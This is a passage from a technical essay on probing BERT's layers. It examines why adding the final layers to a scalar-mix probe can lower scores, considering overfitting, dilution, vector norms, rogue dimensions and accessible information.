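By a standard large-sample result, one superfluous parameter raises the expected loss on new examples by about $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The smallest of the eight training sets, for relations, has about 6,900 examples, so the increase is about 0.00007. For part of speech, with 2.1 million examples, it is about 0.0000002, so the mixing weight can't do noticeable harm by overfitting alone in either case.

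Adding a layer could still do harm through the rest of the probe. When the new layer's weight rises, all 1,024 values in the mixed vector change, and the other 262,400 parameters adapt to them. If the new values make it easier to fit accidental patterns in the training sentences, raising the weight lowers the training loss, so training keeps raising it. The probe could already overfit, and the new layer would give it more accidental patterns to fit. This is probably the most sensible reading of the suggestion that the last layers supply distracting features.

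Extra dimensions may not be the main danger, even when training data is scarce. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) probed two 12-layer models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as naming the case of a noun or the tense of a verb. Each task had only 2,000 training sentences. Their usual probe had a single hidden layer of 50 units and received a scalar mix of the embeddings and all 12 layers. They also tried concatenating the embeddings and layers, which increased the input from 768 numbers to 9,984 and the hidden layer's weights from about 38,000 to about 499,000. On average over the tasks, the concatenation did slightly better than the mix.

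So peaking didn't appear in conditions that should favour it, although Acs and colleagues randomly switched off 20% of the probe's inputs during training and stopped training early, both of which limit overfitting. The concatenation also avoids a problem specific to sums, which may be why it did better.

### Dilution

Adding a layer to a weighted sum changes what the probe receives from all the other layers. The mixing weights usually start out equal, so the last layer begins with 1/25 (4%) of the total weight in BERT-large and 1/13 (7.7%) in BERT-base. An unhelpful layer dilutes the useful signal if training doesn't reduce its weight.

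The weights in the study by Acs and colleagues stayed close to equal. In every task, the largest weight was at most 2.22 times the smallest for multilingual BERT and 2.24 times for XLM-RoBERTa, so no layer's weight fell below about 3.6%, which is less than half of an equal share but far from zero. The lowest entropy they measured for the weights was 3.62 bits, equivalent to an even split among 12.3 layers, compared with 3.7 bits if all 13 weights were equal.

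Tenney and colleagues found nearly equal weights across layers for two of their eight tasks (relations and semantic proto-roles). For the syntactic tasks, the weights tended to concentrate on a few layers.

How much harm can a 4% share do? In a simple model, the lower layers together supply a feature with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within each class. The new layer supplies pure noise with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If the new layer has weight $w$, the error is

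$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\tau^2}}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and no new layer, the error is 2.28%. If the new layer gets 4% of the weight and has a standard deviation of 1, similar to the overall spread of the useful feature, the error rises only to 2.31%. The weaker signal doesn't raise the error in itself, because the probe can scale it up again. The layer's noise does raise it, but only slightly, because the formula squares the layer's small weight. To raise the error by a full point, to about 3.2%, the noise would need a standard deviation of 5.

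The real result may be better than this, because a probe has 1,024 positions and can rely on those where the new layer is least noisy. It could also be worse if the new layer carries the same distinction with the opposite sign, which would cancel part of the signal as well as add noise.

Dilution also makes ordinary overfitting worse. Trunk's formula holds for any set of means if $S$ is the sum of their squares, so we can use it for a mixed vector whose width stays at 1,024. Suppose a new layer reduces $S$ from 4 to 3.5. With known means, the error rises from 2.3% to 3.1%. With means estimated from 100 examples, it rises from 14.5% to 17.3%. The number of features and the noise in the estimates stay the same, but the signal is weaker relative to that noise. An experimenter would see a larger gap between training and held-out scores and might reasonably call it overfitting, even though dilution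 caused the increase.

### Layers of different lengths

A layer's influence on the sum depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its vectors. A layer whose vectors are ten times longer than another's contributes as much with a weight of 4% as the other does with a weight of 40%. If the last layers had much longer vectors than the rest, they would dominate the sum even when all layers had equal weights.

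Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured the length, or norm, of the vectors for 500 sampled tokens in each layer of BERT and of XLNet, a language model that learns to predict words in varying orders. In XLNet, the embeddings had far smaller norms than the higher layers. Other researchers had found that probes give XLNet's embeddings a large weight and concluded that they were especially informative. Fayyaz and colleagues argued that the large weights only compensated for the vectors' short length.

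In BERT, the norms stayed at about the same level from layer to layer, as expected, since each layer ends by normalising its output. Differences in norm are therefore an unlikely cause of the drops in BERT, although Fayyaz and colleagues caution that even minor differences might affect the weights. Two vectors of equal length can also differ greatly in a single position, which would affect a probe that relies on that position.

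Peters and colleagues found that the scale of the input can determine whether training works. They tested ELMo's top layer alone, with and without $\gamma$, a factor that multiplies the vector by a number. Without $\gamma$, a system for judging whether one sentence follows from another did much worse than with no ELMo vectors, and training failed completely for a semantic-role system. The vectors held the same information in both cases. These were large systems with their own recurrent networks, so a small probe may be less sensitive to scale.

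### How far the weights can move

The softmax makes it slow work to remove a layer from the mix. The numbers $a$ that go into it are called logits. If 25 layers start with equal weights and one of them is to fall to a weight $w$ while the others stay equal, its logit must lie below theirs by

$$\ln\frac{1-w}{24\,w}$$

For $w = 0.001$, this is about 3.7. The gradient also shrinks on the way down. If $g_k$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight $s_k$, the loss changes with the logit $a_k$ at the rate

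$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k} = s_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j s_j g_j\Big)$$

so a layer whose weight is already small gets only a weak push towards zero.

Tenney and colleagues trained their edge probes with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients. This offsets much of the shrinking, but a typical step is still no larger than the learning rate, which started at 0.0001. Lowering one logit by 3.7 would then take about 37,000 steps, all in the same direction, or about half as many if the other 24 logits rose at the same speed. For part of speech, with 116,000 training sentences in batches of 32, 37,000 steps are roughly ten passes through the data. In practice it would take longer, because gradients vary in sign from batch to batch and the procedure halves the learning rate after five validations without improvement.

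The same arithmetic may explain why Acs and colleagues found such even weights. With 2,000 examples in batches of 128 and an average of 22 passes, their probes trained for about 350 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, a logit could move by about 0.35. Two logits moving in opposite directions could end up 0.7 apart, which makes one weight twice the other. The most uneven mixes they found had a ratio of 2.2, about what a slightly longer run would allow. Nearly equal weights are therefore weak evidence that the layers are equally useful, because the probes had little time to learn uneven ones.

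This may also apply to one of Tenney and colleagues' results. They took the even weights for relations and semantic proto-roles as a sign that BERT spreads this information over many layers. But their procedure checks proto-role probes every 100 steps and stops after 20 checks without improvement, so a run could end after little more than 2,000 steps. By then, the largest weight could be at most about 1.5 times the smallest. A run that kept improving would last longer, but they don't report the number of steps.

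In the syntactic tasks, by contrast, the weights did concentrate on certain layers, so training must have lasted long enough to separate them. The late drops probably occurred in these same tasks, so weights that barely moved are not a sufficient explanation there, although the last layers' weights may still have been too high.

### Weight penalties, normalisation and layer dropout

When Peters and colleagues introduced the scalar mix, they also added a safeguard to the training loss in some of their systems. This penalty, $\lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_2^2$, pulls the mix towards a plain average of the layers, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the penalty applies to the logits, lowering one of 25 weights to 0.001 adds about 13 to the loss when $\lambda$ is 1, which rules out such a low weight in practice. When $\lambda$ is 0.001, it adds only 0.013.

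They compared these two settings on development data for three tasks.

| Task | Top layer only | All layers, $\lambda = 1$ | All layers, $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic roles | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Letting the weights vary raised the score by 0.2 points in each task. For named entities, which had a smaller training set, Peters and colleagues report that the strength of the penalty made no difference. These results therefore show no sign that free weights overfitted. However, ELMo has only three layers, so its weights had less opportunity to overfit than BERT's.

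A strong penalty on the layer weights would help if they were fitting noise, but it would make dilution worse because it keeps an unhelpful layer's weight close to an equal share. Strengthening the penalty after a drop in score could therefore make the drop larger. A penalty on the classifier's other weights doesn't have this side effect.

Normalising each layer before mixing corrects for unequal norms. Peters and colleagues found that it helped ELMo in some cases, and Fayyaz and colleagues recommend it for probes, especially on XLNet. BERT's layers already have similar norms, so normalising them should make less difference.

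A third safeguard is layer dropout, which removes randomly chosen layers from the mix during training and redistributes their weight among the rest, so the classifier can't depend on any one layer. All layers return to the mix after training, so an unhelpful layer isn't removed permanently. Kondratyuk and Straka (2019), in *75 Languages, 1 Model*, used layer dropout in UDify, a system built on multilingual BERT that predicts parts of speech, word forms and dependency trees in 75 languages. UDify also fine-tunes BERT, so its layers can adapt to the task, unlike frozen layers.

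The simplest remedy for dilution would be to give the mixing weights a higher learning rate than the rest of the probe. This adds no parameters, but it would also make it easier for the probe to put more weight on a layer that only helps it fit noise.

### What the training scores would show

These explanations make different predictions about the training score.

| Cause of the drop | Training score | Held-out score | Change that should remove it |
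|---|---|---|---|
| The probe fits noise in the new layer | rises or stays level | falls | more examples, or stronger regularisation of the classifier |
| The new layer dilutes the sum | falls | falls, often by more | a much lower weight for the layer, or concatenation |
| The new layer's vectors are too long | falls | falls | normalising the layers before mixing |
| The mixing weights move too slowly | falls | falls | longer training, or a higher learning rate for these weights |
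| Training improves the loss at the expense of F1 | F1 falls while the loss improves | F1 falls while the loss improves | a decision threshold chosen for F1 |

If both scores fall, the probe has failed to use information it already had. The three causes listed between overfitting and the mismatch with F1 are hard to tell apart from scores alone, because long vectors and weights that adjust slowly are two reasons why a layer dilutes the sum.

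Training scores can also be uninformative when a probe gets nearly every training example right both with and without the new layer. The training loss is then a better guide. This is a risk in small tasks. An old result for normally distributed classes is that training error badly understates the true error when there are fewer than about three examples per class for each dimension. The relations task is well below that, with about 360 examples per label on average for BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors.

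A more direct test would be to start the larger probe from the smaller one's trained weights, with the new layer's logit set to give it a weight of 0.001. The two probes should have nearly the same score before further training. If further training improved the training score but lowered the held-out score, the probe would be overfitting to the new layer. If the held-out score stayed level or rose, the original drop would have come from training that started with equal weights and failed to reach the smaller probe's solution.

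## What do BERT's final layers contain that could distract a probe?

During pretraining, BERT's last layer mainly supplies the vectors that the model uses to predict words. Word identity is therefore an obvious candidate for a distracting feature. Vectors in the upper layers also point in similar directions, which could distract a probe too.

### What predicting a masked word requires

To predict a masked word, BERT's output head turns the final vector $\mathbf{h}$ at that position into a probability for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

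$$p(v \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbf{e}_v \cdot g(\mathbf{h}) + b_v\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big(\mathbf{e}_u \cdot g(\mathbf{h}) + b_u\big)}$$

Here $g$ is a small learned transformation, $\mathbf{e}_v$ is a vector for token $v$, and $b_v$ is a single number. The sum runs over the vocabulary, which Devlin and colleagues set at 30,000 tokens. BERT also uses the vectors $\mathbf{e}_v$ as its input embeddings, as *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020) notes. To predict a word, the top layer must therefore produce a vector that $g$ can map back towards that word's input embedding.

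BERT's word-prediction head can distinguish "cat" from "dog" only if their final vectors differ. A part-of-speech probe doesn't need that difference because both words are singular nouns. Picking one of 30,000 tokens takes up to 14.9 bits of information, while picking one of 50 part-of-speech tags takes at most 5.6.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, distinguish two uses of a token's vector inside a model. The vector helps to predict the output at its own position, and the model uses it to build the vectors of other tokens. The second use ends at the last layer, because no layer follows it. Except in the vector that BERT uses for next-sentence prediction, pretraining doesn't train the last layer to keep grammatical information unless it helps to predict the word at the same position.

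Probing studies normally use ordinary text without masks, but BERT's last layer still has to predict words in it. BERT is also trained to predict words at some unmasked positions, where the visible word is as likely to be random as correct. Nothing in the input marks these positions, so the model has to use context to determine whether each visible word belongs. In ordinary text, nearly every word does, so the final vector should mostly identify the word already in the input.

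### The return to the word's identity

Voita and colleagues tested how well a token's identity is preserved from layer to layer. They trained transformers with six layers and vectors of 512 numbers separately on three tasks: translation, predicting the next word, and predicting masked words as BERT does. The models had the same training text, architecture and starting weights, so differences between them should come from the task.

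To measure what a layer keeps, they collected its vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. They then computed the mutual information between the token $T$ and the cluster $C$:

$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

This is zero if the cluster carries no information about the token. Its maximum is about 10 bits, the amount needed to identify one of 1,000 equally frequent tokens.

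In the next-word model, information about the input token fell steadily with depth, and in the translation model it fell more gently. In the masked-word model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. At positions where the input was a random token and the model had to predict the original, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the original token rose. The upper layers therefore represent the word the model predicts, which in ordinary text is usually the input word.

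Estimating mutual information for vectors of this size is difficult, so Voita and colleagues checked the result with a simpler method. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "is" with "are" and "was". They then counted how many of each vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. This share fell and recovered much as the mutual information estimates had.

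Voita and colleagues also applied the nearest-neighbour method to grammar, using CCG supertags, which are detailed labels that describe how a word combines with the words to its left and right. In the masked-word model, neighbouring vectors shared a supertag less often in the higher layers. They connect this to Tenney and colleagues' 2019 finding that the upper layers contribute less to many tasks.

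Clustering and nearest neighbours can't establish that grammatical information disappeared, because both depend on whatever varies most among the vectors. If differences between words grow, a vector's nearest neighbours will be vectors for the same word, even if smaller grammatical differences remain that a trained probe could pick out. Word identity, which seems to return, may likewise have become more prominent without ever having been absent.

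The models are also only a stand-in for BERT. The patterns held across language pairs, amounts of training data and random starting weights, but all the models had six layers. If the reconstruction stage takes up the same share of a deeper network, it would cover the top four layers of BERT-base and the top eight of BERT-large, more than the one or two layers in the footnote.

### How word identity could mislead a probe

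A probe that can recognise individual words can memorise their labels. Suppose "Mary" appears three times in the training sentences for semantic roles, each time as the agent. The probe can fit all three examples by learning that "Mary" is an agent, but it will then be wrong about "John pushed Mary". This is easiest with rare words, because few training examples contradict the rule. Voita and colleagues found that reconstructing the token seemed to change the vectors of rare words more than those of frequent ones, so the effect may be strongest for words with the fewest training examples.

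However, a cumulative probe already has the embeddings, which identify the word directly, so the last layer can't introduce word identity as a new feature. It can still increase word identity's share of the mixed vector, which leaves a smaller share for information from the context. Word identity would then cause dilution as well as overfitting.

If word identity misleads a part-of-speech probe, the errors should appear mainly on words with an unusual tag, because a word's identity predicts its usual tag. An experimenter could check this by scoring words with usual and unusual tags separately, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did. An equal drop in score for both groups would suggest a different cause.

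### Context-specific and crowded vectors

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, used cosine similarity to study the geometry of BERT-base's layers. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If a layer's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average similarity between randomly chosen words would be about 0. A higher average means the vectors cluster in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

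Ethayarajh defined the self-similarity of a word as the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the average for random words to correct for crowding:

$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_\ell(w) = \underset{j \neq k}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{w,j},\, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_{w,k}\big) \;-\; \underset{x,y}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_x,\, \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}_y\big)$$

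Here $j$ and $k$ are two occurrences of the word $w$, and $x$ and $y$ are randomly chosen words. On average, self-similarity fell towards the top of BERT, so a word's vectors vary more between occurrences in the upper layers. Some of this variation is context that is useful to a probe, but some is irrelevant to the label.

This is compatible with the return to word identity, because a word's vectors can become less similar to each other and still be each other's nearest neighbours. Ethayarajh also built one fixed vector per word from each layer, using the direction that best summarises the word's occurrences, and tested them on nine benchmarks of word meaning. Layer 12 did slightly better than layer 11 on seven. On SimLex999, a test of word similarity, the score fell from 0.320 at layer 2 to 0.221 at layer 11, then rose to 0.233 at layer 12. The rise is small, but it fits a partial return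 to word identity in the last layer.

### One dominant dimension

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced most of the crowding to a few vector dimensions, which they called rogue dimensions. They drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split each pair's cosine similarity into the contributions of the 768 dimensions. They then removed the dimension with the largest contribution and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the other 767 explained. They repeated the test with straight-line distance, removing the dimension with the highest variance.

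| BERT layer | Average similarity of random tokens | Share due to the largest dimension | Variation in similarity explained without the largest dimension | Variation in distance explained without the most variable dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.224 | 79% | 58.0% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 34.3% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 0.396 | 82% | 11.9% | 76.2% |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 4.6% | 43.4% |
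| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 21.3% | 99.0% |

The effect is strongest in layer 11, the second-to-last layer, on all four measures. Ethayarajh also found much more crowding in that layer than in the final one.

By a rough calculation, the dominant dimension accounts for an average of at least 45% of a vector's squared length in layer 11 (0.884 × 0.506) and at least 25% in layer 12, compared with 0.13% if all 768 dimensions were equal. These are minimums because the dimension's contribution to the average similarity can't exceed its average share of squared length. Fayyaz and colleagues found that vectors in different BERT layers have similar lengths, but the layers can still differ greatly in how that length is distributed across dimensions.

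Removing the most variable dimension barely changes the distances in layer 12, so no single dimension accounts for much of the variation between words there. The dimension that dominates similarity in that layer must be mainly an offset, a large value that nearly all tokens share, which a probe can cancel with its bias term. In layer 11, however, one dimension also varies strongly between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input, neither of which helps much with most probing tasks.

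In Liu and colleagues' single-layer scores, BERT-base's layer 12 almost always did worse than layer 11. If dominant dimensions caused the fall in scores, we would expect layer 11 to do worst and layer 12 to recover. A cumulative probe's input also includes dominant dimensions well before the last layers are added, because a single dimension supplies at least two-thirds of the average similarity in every layer from 2 upwards. However, both geometric studies measured 12-layer models, while the footnote's bar charts are for the 24-layer BERT-large, whose top layers may have a different geometry.

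### What a trained probe can correct

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether dominant, or "rogue", dimensions hide useful information. They compared the similarity of word vectors with human ratings of how similar the words' meanings are. They then repeated the comparison after standardising the vectors, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After standardising, the later layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. They concluded that the final layers keep information about word meaning, although rogue dimensions obscure it.

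Cosine similarity has no adjustable weights, so it can't compensate for a dominant dimension. A linear probe can, because any score it could compute from standardised vectors is also available from the original ones:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,h_i + \Big(b - \sum_i \frac{w_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

A linear probe can reproduce the effect of standardisation by dividing each weight by its dimension's standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and changing its bias. Standardisation can still make training faster, and it changes the effect of a penalty on large weights. Without standardisation, that penalty makes the probe rely less on dimensions with little variance. If training stops early or the penalty is strong, a poorly scaled layer may score lower even though a linear probe could in principle use all its information.

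A scalar mix has only one weight per layer and adds the layers before the classifier can rescale any dimension. If a dimension is noisy in layer 12 but carries a helpful signal in layer 8, the mix can't suppress the noise without also reducing everything else from layer 12. Standardising each layer before mixing would limit how much any one dimension could contribute. An experimenter could repeat the cumulative probes this way, using means and standard deviations from the training data. If the drops in score from the last layers disappeared, the scale of individual dimensions would be the likely cause.

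### Masking 5% of the dimensions

A more direct test of distracting features is to remove some dimensions and see whether the score rises. Jiang, Yang and Choi (2019) did this in *Incremental Sense Weight Training for the Interpretation of Contextualized Word Embeddings* for word-sense disambiguation (deciding, for example, whether "bank" means a riverside or a financial institution).

For each word sense in a labelled training corpus, they repeatedly set groups of dimensions to zero and checked whether the vectors for that sense became more similar to one another. From these trials they learned how important each dimension was to the sense, then permanently set the least important 5% to zero, which is about 51 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions. To classify a new occurrence of a word, they compared its vector with those of up to five of the nearest training occurrences.

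In BERT-large, masking improved the scores of about half the layers, including the last ten, and raised the last layer's score by about 3 points. This is the best evidence that BERT's top layer contains features that can disturb a classifier. The procedure keeps dimensions that make vectors more similar, so it probably kept the dominant ones, which add a shared offset to all vectors. It would more readily remove dimensions that differ between occurrences of the same sense, which are closer to what Tenney and colleagues meant by distracting features.

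The result doesn't carry over directly to a trained probe, because a probe can learn a small weight for an unhelpful dimension, while a nearest-neighbour classifier gives every dimension a fixed influence. Jiang and colleagues also used a different mask for each sense. For each new occurrence, they tried the masks of all the word's known senses and kept the one that brought its neighbours closest. Part of the gain may therefore come from adapting the comparison to each sense. They report no test with randomly chosen masks, which would help separate this effect from that of removing unhelpful dimensions.

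In BERT-base, masking helped only the first three layers, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why the deeper ones did not improve. When the classifier received BERT's last four layers side by side, masking lowered the score from 67.3 to 64.5. In ELMo, masking raised the scores of single layers by 0.3 to 0.9 points but lowered the score of the combined layers from 63.8 to 63.0. Removing dimensions therefore helped some layers on their own but lowered the score when the classifier received several layers, as a cumulative probe does.

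### Re-initialising the top layers

In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced all the pretrained weights in BERT-large's top layers with random ones before fine-tuning the model on small datasets. They chose how many layers to reset, from one to six, by the score on validation data. They also reset the pooler, a small component above the last layer that prepares the vector for classifying a whole text.

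With the usual three passes through the data, re-initialising raised the average test score in all 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues then trained both versions for longer. The table gives average scores over 20 runs for five of the comparisons.

| Task | Training examples | Usual training: pretrained top | Usual training: new top | Longer training: pretrained top | Longer training: new top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
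| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 1,000 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 1,000 | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 1,000 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | about 2,500 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | about 8,500 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

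On MNLI, the advantage of the new layers shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3. Three passes over 1,000 examples take only 96 training steps, and the pretrained top layers needed more steps to adapt. The training loss also fell faster with the new layers. Most of the harm therefore came from slow learning. Overfitting would have produced a good fit to the training data and a poor score on new examples.

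Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT's top layers are over-specialised to the pretraining task. But a frozen model's weights don't change, so weights that are a poor starting point for fine-tuning may still produce vectors that a probe can use. The classifier in these experiments also reads only the top layer, like a single-layer probe, and has no direct access to lower layers. A re-initialised layer still passes on much of what it receives, because each step within it adds its input to its output. Re-initialising the top layers therefore partly amounts to moving the classifier to a lower layer, and the gains fit the single-layer results better than they explain a drop in a scalar mix's score.

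Another way to test for over-specialisation is to change the output head during pretraining. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* separates the input and output embeddings so that their sizes can differ, mainly in multilingual models. It concludes that larger output embeddings keep the last layers from over-specialising to the pretraining task, presumably because a larger head can do more to distinguish words. But separating the embeddings does not always help. In experiments with newer language models, *Leviathan* (2026) found that a model with fully separate embeddings did worse than one with shared embeddings, despite having about 50% more parameters. If the demands of the output head cause the drop in probe scores at the last layers, frozen probes should show a smaller drop in a model with larger output embeddings.

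## Does a lower score mean that information was lost?

If a layer loses information, a single-layer probe on it can score lower. The loss alone can't lower the score of a cumulative probe, which still has the earlier layers. Even for a single-layer probe, "lost" can mean either that the layer no longer contains the information or that the probe can no longer extract it.

### What a layer can lose

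BERT computes each layer from the one below. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what such a computation can achieve. For a label $Y$, any data $X$ and any function $g$,

$$I(Y;X) \ge I\big(Y;g(X)\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing data can remove information about the label but can't add any. If $S$ is the sentence and $\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}$ stands for the vectors of all its tokens at layer $\ell$, then

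$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathbf{H}^{(0)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;\mathbf{H}^{(L)})$$

so the top layer as a whole never holds more information about the label than a lower layer.

Probes rarely take a whole layer as input, however. A single token's vector can gain information from its neighbours as it passes through the layers. It can also lose information that another token's vector keeps, so when a single-layer probe's score falls from one layer to the next, the information may still be elsewhere in the later layer.

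When a cumulative probe concatenates layers, its earlier input can be recovered from the new one by deleting the new layer's numbers, so the inequality guarantees that the new input holds at least as much information about the label. This guarantee doesn't extend to a scalar mix, because the weighted sum of layers 0 to 24 does not determine the sum of layers 0 to 23. At any fixed weights, the longer sum may hold less information about the label. The only safeguard is that the probe can learn a weight near zero for the new layer.

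### The argument that BERT loses nothing

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the data-processing inequality to question layer probing altogether. They assumed that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different tokens in context. In principle, one could then work backwards from the vectors to the sentence, and applying the inequality in both directions gives

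$$I(Y;S) \ge I\big(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)\big) \ge I\big(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(Y;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal. BERT's vectors would then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text. If this holds for the top layer, no lower layer, taken as a whole, would have lost any of that information either, because BERT computes the top layer from the lower ones.

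Pimentel and colleagues called their assumption mild because there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences, although they ignored the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Later work supports the assumption for decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that these models almost surely give different texts different final vectors. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector. The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions, but BERT has the same kinds of components, which makes the assumption plausible.

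Pimentel and colleagues also drew a conclusion about the choice of probe. Let $R$ be the probe's input, $H(Y)$ the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H_q(Y \mid R)$ the average cross-entropy of a probe $q$. Then

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big], \qquad I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$, and it is never negative. Apart from sampling error in the test set, every probe therefore underestimates the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate. For English parts of speech, the estimates were 3.61 bits for $H(Y)$ and 0.23 for $H_q(Y \mid R)$, so BERT's vectors hold at least 3.38 bits. If a probe on another layer gave 3.30 bits, the minimum for that layer would be lower, but this wouldn't show that the layer holds less information.

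In some of their experiments, the score was lower even though, under their assumption, no information was missing. They probed multilingual BERT and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context, in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. They assume that BERT's vector for a token determines the word. The word determines its fastText vector, so BERT can't hold less information than fastText. Yet for part of speech, BERT scored 0.03 to 0.13 bits lower than fastText in Basque, Finnish, Indonesian, Tamil and Turkish, and the same in Telugu.

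Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's lower scores to limited training data. But data size alone doesn't predict where BERT scores lower, because it was behind in Finnish with about 163,000 training words and ahead in Marathi with only 3,000. Although these probes replaced one input with another instead of adding to it, their scores show that even a carefully chosen probe can do worse on an input that holds at least as much information.

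### Replies to the argument

Suppose we number all possible sentences and represent each one by its number. The number identifies the sentence, so it has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors do, but it is far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues give this example and also point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. They conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much work it takes to extract the label.

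Recovering text from one layer's vectors can take a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues' method goes through the text from left to right, running candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed vector. A part-of-speech probe can't do this kind of search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the vectors allow only one correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

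In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) raised the practical objection that complex probes are hard to analyse. They preferred linear probes because they wanted to use the learned weights to see which dimensions matter.

Pimentel and colleagues had already accepted part of this criticism. They acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract. They also urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, and mentioned one possible definition published earlier the same year.

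### Accessible information

That definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin by choosing a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, such as all linear ones, and define

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

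Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ when its input is $x$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest average loss that the family $\mathcal{V}$ can reach or approach. The accessible information $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is how much this lowest loss falls when the probes receive the input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ equals mutual information.

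With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, because a computation can make information easier to extract. Decrypting a message, for example, can raise its accessible information from almost nothing to a great deal. A computation can also make information harder to extract. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form may hold much information in total but little that a restricted family can use.

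Accessible information can therefore rise and fall from layer to layer even if mutual information stays the same. The fall in single-layer scores at the top of BERT-large is best understood as a fall in accessible information. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, so their results suggest that the last layers make part of speech less accessible to them, but don't show that the information has been lost.

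### Why the true value can't fall but the estimate can

Xu and colleagues require that a probe be able to ignore its input, a condition they call optional ignorance. Hewitt and colleagues extend the condition to several inputs, so that a probe can ignore any of them and still use the rest. Linear probes and small trainable networks meet this condition because their weights on any input can be set to zero.

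A network whose first layer has frozen random weights does not meet the condition, because it mixes its inputs before any trainable weight can separate them. A scalar mix with learned weights meets it only in the limit, which is enough here because the definition uses the lowest loss the family can approach. A plain average of the layers does not meet it, because it has no adjustable weights and so can't exclude any layer.

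Now let $A$ be the layers a probe already has, $B$ the new layer, and $\mathcal{V}_A$ the probes in $\mathcal{V}$ that ignore $B$. Then

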